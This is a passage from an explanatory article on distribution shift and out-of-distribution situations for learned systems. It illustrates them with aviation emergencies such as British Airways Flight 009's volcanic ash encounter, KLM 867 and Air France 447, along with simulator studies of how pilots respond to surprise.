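# Can learned systems handle situations nobody anticipated? From volcanic ash in flight to flooded roads

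## What it means for a situation to be outside the training data

In machine learning, a program takes its behaviour from past examples instead of from rules written by an engineer. Some situations have no past examples. The *Manual on Volcanic Ash, Radioactive Material and Toxic Chemical Clouds* from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, opens with such a case. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flying from Kuala Lumpur to Perth lost power on all four engines at 37,000 feet, in a cloud of volcanic ash that its crew did not know was there. The question is whether a learned system could cope with an event like that, and how.

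### Learned and programmed automation

Take a program that finds the runway in a picture from a camera on an aircraft's nose. Its developers collect many pictures and write down, for each picture x, the correct position of the runway, y. They choose a formula f with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters and written θ. They also choose a loss L, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, such as the distance between the position the program gives and the true one. A computer then adjusts the parameters little by little to make the average loss over the n examples as small as it can:

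minimise over θ: (1/n) × the sum over all examples i of L( f(x_i; θ), y_i )

The developers check the result on pictures they had held back, and install it.

Every term in that sum comes from one of the n examples, so the sum does not measure the program's error on a picture unlike any of them. The program will still return a runway position for such a picture, because the formula gives an output for any input of the right size. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, accordingly told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that regulators cannot separate a machine-learning model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

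To build a classic autopilot, engineers instead study the aircraft in a wind tunnel or a computer simulation of airflow, record how it responds under various conditions, and write the resulting aerodynamic model into the software. That model normally defines how the autopilot changes thrust and moves the control surfaces, according to an Aerospace America article on autonomous airliners.

Programmed automation also fails, but afterwards we can usually identify the assumption that was wrong. In the Air France crash of 2009, ice crystals probably built up in the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes that measure airspeed. Their readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disengaged. In the Lion Air crash of 2018, a program called MCAS, which is meant to lower the nose when the aircraft seems close to a stall, lowered it about 20 times because of false readings of the angle between the wing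 and the oncoming air. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* describes a third case from 2010, when an engine of a Qantas A380 exploded and the debris cut hundreds of cables. Working from bad data, the automation advised the crew to pump fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored the advice and landed safely.

With a learned system, the corresponding assumption may not be written down anywhere. It is implicit in the pictures the developers happened to collect. Engineers of conventional systems derive behaviour from requirements, one level at a time, and EASA doubts that anyone can fully describe a learned system that way. This is one reason why, as EASA noted in its March 2024 concept paper, some applicants for approval are returning to knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit logic and stated facts.

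Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford aeronautics researcher, told Aerospace America that the makers of any autonomous system have to commit to a program before they have seen all the variability of the world. His own method computes the best decision in advance for every scenario in a mathematical model. Programmers simplify the model down to hundreds of millions of possible outcomes, but these include only what the model can represent, so an unforeseen event may still fall outside them.

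### The training distribution and the ways it can shift

The training distribution is the range of situations from which the examples came, together with how often each one occurred. It is written p_train(x, y), the probability of each pairing of an input with its right answer. A good score on held-back pictures predicts good performance in service only if the situations the system meets there come from the same distribution. Developers often take this for granted, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the closed-world assumption. When the two distributions differ, the difference is called distribution shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as p_train ≠ p_test, where p_test is the distribution of whatever the system meets after training. A single situation is out-of-distribution,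 or OOD, when it is very improbable under the training distribution or absent from it.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and right answers, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose the developers of the runway finder collected their pictures by day and an airline uses it at night. The brightness and contrast of the pictures have changed, but the runway is in the same place. Hodge and colleagues trace such shifts to faulty sensors, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, lopsided sampling (some data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect), and use in places the makers never intended.

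**Label shift** is a change in how common each condition is, while each condition looks the same as before, so p(x|y) is constant. Suppose a certain vibration pattern is ten times as likely from a worn bearing as from a sound one. If one engine in 100 in the training data had a worn bearing, an engine showing the pattern has a worn bearing with probability 0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99), or about 9%. In an older fleet where one engine in five has a worn bearing, that probability is 0.2 × 10 / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8), or about 71%. A monitor that learned the 9% figure will miss worn bearings in the older fleet, even though no single engine there looks unusual.

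**Concept shift** changes the relation between the input and the right answer, p(y|x), even when the inputs look ordinary. After the Lion Air sensor failed, for example, a high reading no longer meant that the nose should go down. MCAS was a programmed system, but a learned controller that relied on the same reading would have the same problem. Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults under covariate shift, which is the right category for a blurred camera. A sensor that returns plausible false numbers is arguably worse, because a check for unusual inputs may not detect the fault.

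Finally, a system may encounter something that fits none of its categories, which much of the literature calls **semantic shift**. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle encountered by a system that has no concept of one. A hypothetical engine monitor in 1982 might have had only two categories, mechanical damage and fuel trouble. ICAO records that the first inspection of the British Airways engines revealed neither, so either answer would have been wrong.

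Authors do not use these names consistently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats "semantic" and "label" shift as the same thing, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts new classes as concept shift. Real shifts also combine types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and studies combinations of the two. The ash encounter was also a mixture, because the crew had both strange inputs (an acrid smell, a glow around the windows, light shining out through the fan blades) and a cause that nobody had listed as a possibility.

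### Rare but known, or unanticipated

A rare but known situation seldom occurs, but designers or trainers have foreseen it. One example is the failure of a single engine, for which crews have a drill. A situation is unanticipated if, when it occurred, no designer or trainer had foreseen it and no procedure covered it. The distinction depends on whose knowledge one means and on the date.

Aircraft had encountered volcanic ash long before 1982. *Encounters of Aircraft with Volcanic-Ash Clouds*, by Guffanti, Casadevall and Mayberry, cites 83 encounters from an earlier compilation, the first in 1935. According to ICAO, aviation already knew that ash could sandblast cockpit windows and block pitot tubes, but had not recognised that it could stop every engine on an airliner. Suspicion fell on the volcano within days of the British Airways flight, and a second 747 lost power in the same area about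 three weeks later. ICAO issued interim guidelines and in March 1987 adopted formal international rules on warnings and on routes around ash. When a KLM 747 lost all four engines to ash over Alaska in December 1989, the event was physically much the same as the one in 1982, but it was now a rare, known hazard.

Aircraft encounters with volcanic ash have stayed rare. There were 129 reported encounters between 1953 and 2009, nine of which involved some degree of engine shutdown in flight (Morton, 2017, *Ash vs. airplanes*). Every engine designer today can know about ash, yet a training set of flight recordings may still contain no case of it. Conversely, an archive could hold the trace of an ash encounter that nobody recognised as one.

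Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars to distinguish what the designers know from what the data contain. The designers did not plan for Chinese signs. Their plans include rare European signs, but the detector may not learn these because so few training pictures show them. Other signs have enough pictures, but the detector fails to learn them because of how its developers set up the training. A driver would see a misread sign in each case, but the first calls for a wider specification, the second for more data and the third for better training. A description of an event as "unanticipated" is therefore incomplete unless it also says who did not anticipate the event and when.

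### Noticing, diagnosing and acting

Coping with an unfamiliar situation requires noticing that something is unfamiliar, diagnosing what it is, and choosing a tolerable response. These abilities correspond roughly to the stages of an autonomous system that Hodge and colleagues describe. Sensors capture information, perception components turn it into concepts such as "pedestrian" or "stall", planning components predict the results of different actions and select one, and controllers carry it out.

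These abilities can fail separately. On the Air France flight, the automation detected a problem and disengaged, which is a crude form of noticing. The crew then had to diagnose the problem, but according to the French investigators, as reported in Aerospace America, they never seemed to understand that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people aboard died. On the Lion Air flight, the software did not detect that anything was wrong. The crew evidently did, since they fought the software, but they did not manage to switch it off, and all 189 people aboard died.

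The British Airways crew knew at once that they were in trouble and brought everyone down alive without knowing the cause. ICAO attributes the engines' restart to the aircraft happening to fly out of the ash into clear air as it descended without power. An action can turn out well without a diagnosis, so a test that scores only the outcome can't show whether the action was based on one.

### Operational design domain and fallback

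Engineers try to contain the problem by defining in advance an automated system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as which roads or runways, how much rain, and what maximum wind speed. Safety claims hold only within those conditions. The idea is best known from self-driving cars, and aviation took it up for learned systems quite recently. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) presented *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as the first rigorous treatment of the idea for aircraft products.

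An ODD lists only the conditions its authors thought of, so it can miss unanticipated ones. If someone had written an ODD for a 747 in 1982 in terms of altitude, wind, rain and visibility, the British Airways flight would very likely have counted as inside it, because the aircraft was at cruising height and the weather radar showed clear skies that night. The training data may also fail to cover a situation inside the ODD, as the rare European traffic sign shows.

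Fallback is the response when the main system can no longer be relied on. In Standardland's glossary of standards, the entry *fallback* says that for road vehicles, either a person takes over the driving or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". This happens when conditions fall outside the system's operational design domain (ODD) or the system fails. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels of automation partly by who does the driving and who provides the fallback.

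An airliner at 37,000 feet cannot stop at the roadside as a car often can, so in practice its fallback has been the crew. Kochenderfer worries that a system may fail in some very unusual way and hand control to a person who does not know how to recover. Communications of the ACM reports that EASA concluded nobody could yet show that a cruise with one pilot on duty would be as safe as one with the present two. The agency is nonetheless preparing for systems that rely less on people. In June 2026 it released a new draft of its concept paper that extends to what it calls advanced automation, where a person intervenes little or not at all while the system is running. The fallback for such a system would have to be largely built into its design.

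### Systems that have read about the event

For a runway finder, one can in principle check whether any training picture resembles the case at hand. This is much harder for large language models. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing, so the training distribution is a distribution over texts, and calling a situation improbable under it is a claim about what people have written. People have written a great deal about the British Airways flight, including a book by one of the passengers, so the story very probably appears many times in the training data of a broadly trained model.

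If a model has only read about an event, whether that counts as training for it depends on which ability is in question. Having read that ash stops engines could plausibly help the model diagnose the problem. It would help less with acting, because a learned autopilot would train on each second's instrument readings paired with the right control movements, and an account of a flight does not include those pairs. It might help least with noticing the problem, if the first signs arrive as sensor data that no article reproduces. Broad training does not guarantee reliability either. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large models that serve many purposes, warns that they too can make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

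To show that no training case applies, someone would have to search the whole training set, which outsiders often cannot obtain, and know what to search for. For volcanic ash in a jet engine, a useful precedent might be a passage on sand in helicopter turbines, or one that never mentions aircraft and describes minerals that melt in a furnace and harden on its walls. Tests have the same problem, because a model that does well on a published accident may have reasoned through it or remembered the report. If the accident happened after the training data ends, the model cannot have memorized a report of it, but the data may still contain a close precedent. Testers can also invent an event, but they will probably build it from things people have already written about.

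## Volcanic ash and other unforeseen emergencies: what the crews did

British Airways Flight 009, the 747 that lost all its engines to ash in 1982, seems to have no official accident report. Albright, in *Case Study British Airways 9*, knows of none, and relies on a 1986 article by Jack Diamond in the aviation journal The Log and on a book by Stanley Stewart, another British Airways captain. The crew did not know what was happening inside the engines, but their decisions are easier to judge if the reader does.

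### How ash stops a jet engine

A jet engine draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas escape through a turbine, which drives the compressor. According to Nield (2010) in Geoscientist Online, each engine on this 747 took in 150 tonnes of air a minute, or roughly 417,000 cubic metres at cruising height, where a cubic metre of air weighs about 360 grams. If each cubic metre held a tenth of a gram of ash (an illustrative figure), about 42 kg of rock would enter every engine every minute. In an engine of this type most of the air flows around the hot core, but a good deal of ash would still go through it.

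Volcanic ash is pulverised rock and glass, and an airliner hits it at about 222 metres a second. The particles grind away the compressor blades. Jacques Renvier of the French engine maker Snecma told FlightGlobal that this wear can disrupt the airflow until the compressor stalls and the engine loses thrust.

Abrasion is fairly slow, but melting can stop an engine much sooner. ICAO, quoted by Albright, says that ash melts at 1,100°C and that a jet engine at normal thrust operates at 1,400°C. The ash therefore melts in the combustor, where the fuel burns. Behind the combustor are the nozzle guide vanes, fixed blades that steer the gas onto the turbine. They are cooler, so the molten ash sticks to them and hardens into glass.

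As the glass narrows the gaps between the vanes, gas leaves more slowly and pressure builds upstream until the compressor cannot push air against it. The flow then breaks down or briefly reverses, often with bangs and flames. Engineers call this a surge. If the surge puts out the fire in the combustor, the engine has flamed out.

The same chain explains why the engines can start again. An engine at idle or at rest cools below the melting point of ash, so no new glass forms. The glass already on the vanes is brittle when cold, and ICAO thinks that sudden changes in temperature and pressure during a restart break much of it off. Clean air then clears out more. The compressor blades stay worn, but the engine can still run. An aircraft without thrust has to descend, and if the descent takes it out of the cloud, its engines get the clean air they need.

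The ash did not show on the weather radar because the radar was calibrated for moisture, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Eric Moody master of airmanship and understatement* (2024). The ash that Flight 009 met was also very fine, with particles averaging 0.075 mm across. When a particle is much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is about 3 cm on an airliner, its echo weakens with the sixth power of its diameter. A 1.5 mm raindrop is 20 times as wide as the average ash particle, so its echo is about 20⁶, or 64 million, times as strong. The difference is larger still because rock reflects radio waves less well than water does.

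### Flight 009 minute by minute

Diamond wrote about the flight four years later. Smith recorded the captain's own account in *Interview With Eric Moody* almost 32 years after the flight, and the two versions differ on some details.

At about 20:40 local time, on a clear and moonless night, Moody saw only echoes from the sea on the weather radar and left the cockpit to find a toilet. A stewardess soon fetched him back. On the stairs he saw what looked like smoke coming from the floor vents and smelled burning electrics, so he expected an electrical fire. In the cockpit he found the first officer, Roger Greaves, and the flight engineer, Barry Townley-Freeman, watching St Elmo's fire, a glow of static electricity, on the windscreen. Moody had seen it hundreds of times, but never so intense. He checked the radar again for the cloud that should have been producing it and found none.

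At 20:42 Townley-Freeman called out that engine 4 had failed, and he and Greaves shut it down. About a minute later engine 2 failed, and engines 1 and 3 followed within seconds. Moody did not believe it. He told Smith that four engines don't fail unless the crew has made a mistake, such as feeding all of them from one tank.

His training added to the confusion. The airline's crews had practised four-engine failures in the simulator, where the generators always failed too and the autopilot disconnected with a loud klaxon. In the real aircraft, the autopilot stayed engaged. Some engine instruments had frozen, others had dropped off the scale, and amber lights indicated overheated turbines.

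The autopilot was still set to hold 37,000 feet, and without thrust it could do so only by raising the nose. If nobody had intervened, this would have slowed the aircraft until the wings stalled. Moody watched the speed begin to fall, released the altitude hold, and set a descent of 1,200 to 1,300 feet a minute. He also turned left, off the airway. At 20:44 Greaves sent a Mayday. Jakarta's controllers thought he meant that only engine 4 had failed, until another airliner relayed the message.

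While the other two worked through the restart drills, Moody considered what could stop four engines at once. An electrical fault might have tripped a circuit breaker, so they checked them all. For a fuel problem, they needed to turn on every pump and open the valves that let any tank feed any engine. For ice, they needed the engine anti-icing. None of these worked. According to Diamond, the crew still mainly suspected that they had done something wrong.

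A 747 of this type glides about 15 feet forward for each foot it descends, so from 37,000 feet it could glide about 91 nautical miles (169 km) in still air. The crew could not use all of that distance, because there were mountains between them and Jakarta. They decided to turn back out to sea if they reached 12,000 feet without power, which left them 25,000 feet in which to glide about 62 nautical miles.

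They soon had to give up some of that. At 26,000 feet a horn warned of falling cabin pressure, and Greaves's oxygen mask came apart in his hands. Moody chose to dive to thicker air rather than save height and leave his first officer short of oxygen. By 20,000 feet Greaves had put the mask back together, and Moody slowed the descent. The pilots' airspeed indicators now showed different speeds, 320 knots on one side and 270 on the other, because ash had got into the pitot tubes.

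Engine 4 slowly restarted just below 13,000 feet, about 13 minutes after the engines had stopped. Moody recalled that engine 3 followed 1 minute 26 seconds later and the other two half a minute after that, but according to Diamond, all three were running after 90 seconds. The aircraft descended no lower than 12,000 feet.

The crew then climbed to 15,000 feet to cross the mountains, and the glow came back. As Moody reduced thrust, engine 2 began to surge so violently that he feared it would shake itself off the wing. The crew shut it down and descended again.

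At Jakarta the radio beam marking the runway's centreline was working, but the one marking the correct descent was not. Ash had sandblasted the windscreen. Moody could see ahead only through a strip about two inches wide at its left edge, and to use it he had to sit so far to the side that he couldn't reach the thrust levers. The rest of the crew called out height and distance from the runway until the wheels touched.

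### Drills, changed drills and inventions

The table sorts the crew's main actions by how far each departed from what they had learned. "Trained" means they followed normal practice. "Adapted" means they changed a procedure or used it in conditions it was not meant for. "Improvised" means no procedure seems to have applied. Some entries are debatable.

| Action | Kind | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
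| Switched on seat-belt signs and engine igniters | Trained | Ordinary precautions |
| Ran the fire drill on engine 4 | Trained | Captain's standard call after an engine failure |
| Sent a Mayday and turned off the airway | Trained | Conventional at the time |
| Descended on the autopilot | Adapted | The simulator drill assumed that the autopilot would be lost |
| Tried electrical, fuel and icing remedies | Adapted | Known remedies, but no checklist brought them together |
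| Tried to restart engine 4 with the others | Adapted | The manual ruled this out after a fire drill |
| Made the emergency descent with the wheels up | Adapted | The manual called for wheels down, but they might have stuck there before a landing on water |
| Trusted the higher airspeed reading | Improvised | A guess, in case they had been flying too fast for a restart |
| Descended away from the returning glow | Improvised | Based on a link they had noticed themselves |
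| Left the thrust levers alone and used speedbrakes, flaps and wheels to control speed | Improvised | Meant to spare engines they now thought badly damaged |
| Landed by the centreline beam and spoken heights | Adapted | A known type of approach, flown almost without forward vision |

Eight of the eleven actions came from training, either unchanged or adapted. The crew could adapt the rules because they understood what the rules were for. A fire drill normally takes a damaged engine out of use, but Moody reasoned that all four engines must have stopped for the same reason, so engine 4 was no worse than the others. Engine 4 turned out to be the least damaged and was the first to restart.

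The crew never identified the ash during the flight. They came closest at 15,000 feet, when Moody began to suspect that the glow and the engine trouble were connected. From that he knew where not to fly, but he told Smith that at that stage they had no idea why the engines had stopped or restarted. Townley-Freeman was not convinced that it was ash until he was on the ground and found fine black dust on his hands and clothes, and confirmation took two days.

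The crew also had some luck. Stewart, whom Albright quotes, wrote that the aircraft came out of the ash only just in time. But the crew had persisted, trying to start the engines for 13 minutes without any sign that it was working.

After that night, Townley-Freeman wanted longer checklists that covered every relevant item, because he did not trust anyone's memory while "thinking through treacle". Moody was glad to have had him there, and said he would have hated to face the same failure in the later 747-400, which has no flight engineer and shows the crew a scrolling list of messages.

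### KLM Flight 867

On 15 December 1989, a KLM 747-400 less than six months old was descending towards Anchorage, Alaska, while the volcano Redoubt was erupting. ICAO, Boeing and many volcanologists already knew that ash could stop every engine on a plane. *Brief of Accident* (1992), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, records that the crew had heard about the eruption and that controllers were steering the flight around the last known position of the ash.

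That position was out of date. The forecast had the cloud moving at 60 knots, but satellite data later showed it had moved at about 120. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Redoubt's big impact 30 years ago*, volcanologists had also faxed a warning that the pilots did not see. According to Brotak's *Dust in the Wind* (2017), the crew flew into a dark but seemingly harmless cloud without knowing it was ash.

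Smoke and ash entered the cockpit at about 26,000 feet. The crew put on oxygen masks and applied maximum power to climb. A minute later, all four engines slowed to 28–30% of normal speed. The crew also lost their airspeed readings, electrical power was interrupted, and they got a fire warning from the forward cargo hold.

Climbing at full power is about the worst thing a crew can do in volcanic ash, because more power draws in more ash and heats the combustor, so more of the ash melts. It is also a natural reaction to a bad cloud, especially near mountains. Guffanti and colleagues identify a climb at maximum thrust as a key condition for engine shutdown in two of the encounters they studied. Flight 009's crew had left the thrust levers where they were the first time they lost their engines, so lower power might not have saved the KLM flight's engines, but it would probably have given that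 crew more time.

The KLM crew had all four engines running again by 13,300 feet, after eight or nine attempts. The unpowered descent lasted 4 minutes, compared with 16 for Flight 009 in 1982, according to lecture slides from Michigan Tech. One likely reason for the difference is that Flight 009 began its restart attempts far above 28,000 feet, the maximum height for starting its engines in flight, while KLM's engines failed at about that height. Nobody on the KLM flight was hurt, but the repairs cost more than $80 million.

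NTSB investigators found that a Boeing operations bulletin already advised crews to avoid volcanic activity and to reduce thrust to idle if they met ash. KLM had no procedure for ash in a 747 and had given its crews no further instructions, so the pilots lacked the knowledge that mattered most, even though Boeing had it.

### How ash became a known hazard

Kienle's *Volcanic Ash-Aircraft Incidents in Alaska Prior to the Redoubt Eruption* describes encounters in 1953 and 1976 that caused nothing worse than severe sandblasting, which may have encouraged people to think of ash as a threat to windows and paint. But on 25 May 1980, a four-engined Hercules transport lost two engines to ash from Mount St Helens. Albright includes it in a list of engine failures, although he also calls the dangers of ash "undocumented" in 1982. Someone who had read that report could have imagined losing all four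 engines, but no one seems to have warned airline crews that this could happen.

After Flight 009, governments and airlines gradually built a warning system, usually in response to another encounter with ash. *First International Symposium on Volcanic Ash and Aviation Safety* (Casadevall, 1991) describes how it developed. ICAO formed a volcanic ash warnings group in 1982, and Australia set up its own volcano watch for air routes. In 1985 ash from the volcano Soputan damaged another 747, and Indonesia and Australia formed a committee to exchange news of eruptions. ICAO's worldwide rules followed, along with a special form for pilots to report eruptions.

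During the Redoubt eruption, volcanologists devised the colour code that aviation still uses, with yellow for unrest and red for an eruption that is producing ash. In 1991 more than 200 people from 28 countries met in Seattle to compare what volcanologists, pilots and engine makers knew. In the introduction to the proceedings, *Volcanic Ash and Aviation Safety*, Casadevall (1994) counted more than 80 jets damaged by ash in 15 years, seven of which had lost engine power.

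Since aircraft radar cannot show the ash, the system depends on observers elsewhere. Satellites can detect many ash clouds by comparing two bands of infrared light, in which ash and water droplets look different. The method worked poorly on Redoubt's newest clouds, perhaps because they still held a lot of water and large particles. It became useful after the clouds had drifted for about an hour. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres now cover the globe except Antarctica. According to Learmount (2012), in *Ash in Europe next time*, they report four times a day where the ash is and how dense it is likely to be.

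Not everyone was ready to use such a system. Learmount points out that when Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, American authorities, Alaska Airlines and several long-haul carriers had working procedures, but Europe had no contingency plan. The international standard was to avoid ash, which assumed there would always be room to fly around it. There wasn't enough room over crowded Europe, and authorities grounded flights, which cost airlines about €1.7 billion. A Rolls-Royce executive later claimed that modern engines could tolerate ten times as much ash as the authorities had assumed. Europe then adopted interim zones, ranging from a ban on flying at the visible plume to permission to fly further out with extra engine inspections.

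For a crew that still enters ash, ICAO's guidance, as Albright quotes it, begins with recognition. The signs are an acrid or sulphurous smell, haze in the cabin, St Elmo's fire, a white glow at the engine inlets, erratic airspeed and unusual engine behaviour. Any one of them should be enough for the crew to act on. They should then:

- reduce thrust to idle and switch off the automatic throttle, which might raise it again;
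- leave by the shortest route, which may be a descending turn back the way they came, and not try to climb over the ash;
- turn on anti-icing and air conditioning, which take air from the compressor and make a surge less likely;
- start the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that can supply electricity;
- if engines flame out, turn on the ignition, leave the fire switches alone, and try again at once if a start fails;
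- if airspeed readings fail as well, hold the nose one degree below level.

Moody's memory seems to be wrong about the advice to throttle back, which he told Smith took until about 2008 to appear. Boeing's bulletin contained the advice before the KLM flight, and Diamond cites an October 1984 ICAO report that recommended cutting thrust and descending.

Flight 009's crew had to explain a smell, a glow and failing engines, each of which suggested something more familiar than volcanic ash. With the guidance, a crew today can skip most of that diagnosis and only has to recognise the pattern. The same change would help a learned system, because engineers can now label past encounters, simulate new ones, or write the rule directly into the program.

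The list does not cover every way ash can cause trouble. In 2006 both engines of a Gulfstream business jet failed at around 39,000 feet over Papua New Guinea. The air seemed clear, with no smell or haze, so none of the usual signs would have warned the crew. The manufacturer concluded that ash might have blocked a filter in each engine's fuel regulator. Here too, descending allowed the engines to restart.

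### United 232, Qantas 32 and Air France 447

On 19 July 1989 a fan disk broke up in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa. The debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move any of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The designers had considered losing all three systems so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. Captain Al Haynes and his crew found they could steer roughly by giving one wing engine more power than the other, and reduce the aircraft's slow rise and fall by changing the power of both. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward and worked the throttles.

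The crew reached the airport at Sioux City 44 minutes after the failure and crashed on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 112 died, one of them a month later. American investigators had other pilots try the same task in a simulator, and judged that touching down at a chosen place and speed was largely a matter of chance. The investigators praised the crew for doing far more than anyone could reasonably expect. The crew's method was only partly improvised, because Fitch had wondered about control by throttle after an earlier crash in Japan and had practised it in a simulator. Engineers later turned the idea into an automatic controller.

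In 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 shortly after take-off from Singapore. The aircraft still flew well, but the crew had too much information to deal with, because the central monitoring system produced dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure. Australian investigators reported that the crew spent about 50 minutes on them.

The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he gave up on the list of faults and asked what still worked. On an aircraft with thousands of parts, that was a much simpler question, and it mattered more for landing. Unlike most crews, they also had help from two additional captains, who were on board to carry out checks. When the landing software at first returned no answer, the crew corrected its inputs for a dry runway and got a margin of about 100 metres. They tested the aircraft's handling before the approach and landed without injuries.

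In the Air France accident of 2009, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. French investigators found that the readings were unreliable for less than a minute. The established procedure was to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the readings recovered. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

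The warnings made the stall harder to understand. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall, so the alarm stopped while the aircraft was still falling. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose enough for the alarm to start again. Designers had foreseen this event and trainers had covered it to some extent, yet the crew handled it worse than the 1982 crew handled an unknown one. The outcome evidently depends only partly on whether anyone anticipated the event. Flight 009's crew had 13 minutes, a working autopilot and symptoms that built up gradually, while the Air France crew had to fly by hand, at night, from the start.

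### How often crews succeed

These cases show that a crew can land a 747 after losing every engine to an unknown cause, and can bring a DC-10 without flight controls to an airport. We cannot tell from them what proportion of crews would succeed, because that requires a count of every crew that faced a similar problem, including those that failed.

Something close to that count exists for ash. Nine encounters with an engine shutdown have been reported, and none ended in a crash. This record is still compatible with a considerable risk. If each such encounter had the same chance p of ending in a crash, the probability of nine escapes in a row would be (1 − p)⁹, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 28%. Only three of the nine aircraft lost every engine, and for those alone the same calculation allows a risk of up to about 63%.

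Crews from different airlines, with different amounts of warning, all got home, and in most cases this was probably largely because engines recover once they cool and leave the ash. Moody's crew still deserve credit for keeping the aircraft flying until that happened, but Flight 009 is weaker evidence for human ingenuity than it first appears.

Loss of all hydraulic control has a much worse record. In August 1985 Japan Airlines Flight 123, a 747, lost its hydraulic systems and much of its tail fin. Its crew also used engine power to influence the aircraft's path, and kept it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. Judging from United 232 alone would overestimate what crews can do with throttles, though the damage to the two aircraft differed.

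Selection can also make people look worse than they are. Before the Air France accident, airspeed readings had failed in cruise on other aircraft of the same family, and French investigators studied thirteen of those flights. All thirteen ended safely, even though some crews did not recognise the fault, and few people outside aviation have heard of them.

Emergencies that crews resolve early are the hardest to count, because a crew that smells sulphur, turns around and lands may leave only a line in a log. Crashes get official investigations and spectacular rescues get books, so a collection of case reports over-represents the events that became severe. Case reports also cannot show what a different crew or autopilot would have done in the same situation. To find that out, researchers have to put many pilots through the same surprise in a simulator and count the results.

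## Simulator experiments on pilots faced with surprise

Simulator experiments on pilots bear on how experts handle unfamiliar situations: whether they mostly recall similar cases or reason from how things work.

### Recalling cases and reasoning about causes

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions they had made at fires. The researchers expected the commanders to describe weighing options against each other, but most said they had hardly compared options. Klein called their method recognition-primed decision-making.

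A commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind, so he knows which signs matter, what should happen next and what people usually do about it. He then imagines carrying out the usual plan at this fire. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he moves on to the next most typical plan.

In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond, the living room was too hot for a fire of that size, and the house was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. His experience of ordinary kitchen fires had given him firm expectations, so he could notice that something was wrong without diagnosing it.

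An expert can also reason from a causal model of the machine. A pilot who knows that each engine pushes its own side of the aircraft forward can work out that uneven thrust will turn it, even if he has never steered that way. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen called this knowledge-based behaviour. It is slower and takes more effort than following a habit or a rule, but it can work in situations that no rule covers.

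Recognition depends on past cases, as a learned system does. Causal models are learned too, usually from lessons and practice, and a commander who imagines the effects of a plan is already using one. Experts and learned systems may therefore differ only in how far they can go beyond the cases they have met. Experiments can test this for pilots. If pilots mostly match patterns, changing how an emergency appears should hurt their performance, even when the right response is the same.

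### Known emergencies that arrive unexpectedly

Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published such a test in 2013. According to the press account *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), pilots in several recent crashes had not applied skills they had learned in training. The researchers put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them stalls, wind shear (a sudden change of wind) near the ground, and engine failures on take-off, all standard training events. The events sometimes came in the way the pilots knew from training and sometimes when they were not expecting them.

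The pilots responded well and much alike when events came as they had in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. This is roughly what one would expect if much of their skill was tied to the way they had practised it. Situations nobody anticipated are probably harder still, since these events were rare but known.

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise comes from finding that events don't fit one's expectations, and it can happen without anything sudden or intense. A surprised pilot has to find a new explanation for the instrument readings, which the crew of Air France 447 apparently never did. Finding one is harder for a pilot who is also startled or tired, and until then the readings may seem unconnected, which adds to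 the stress.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied surprise by having airline pilots recover from stalls. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely when the stall surprised them than when they knew it was coming. Simulator checks in which pilots are told of each failure in advance therefore test an easier task than pilots will face in the air.

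### What varied practice changed

The Delft and TNO researchers then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. They had 20 airline pilots, who averaged more than 8,000 flying hours, fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them.

In this aircraft each propeller blows air over its wing, which adds lift. If one engine weakens, the aircraft turns and rolls towards that side. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces, but their force is proportional to the square of the airspeed. At 80 knots a surface at a given angle produces about (80/130)², or 38%, of the force it produces at 130 knots. Below roughly 80 knots, with one engine dead and the other at high power, the controls can no longer hold the aircraft level.

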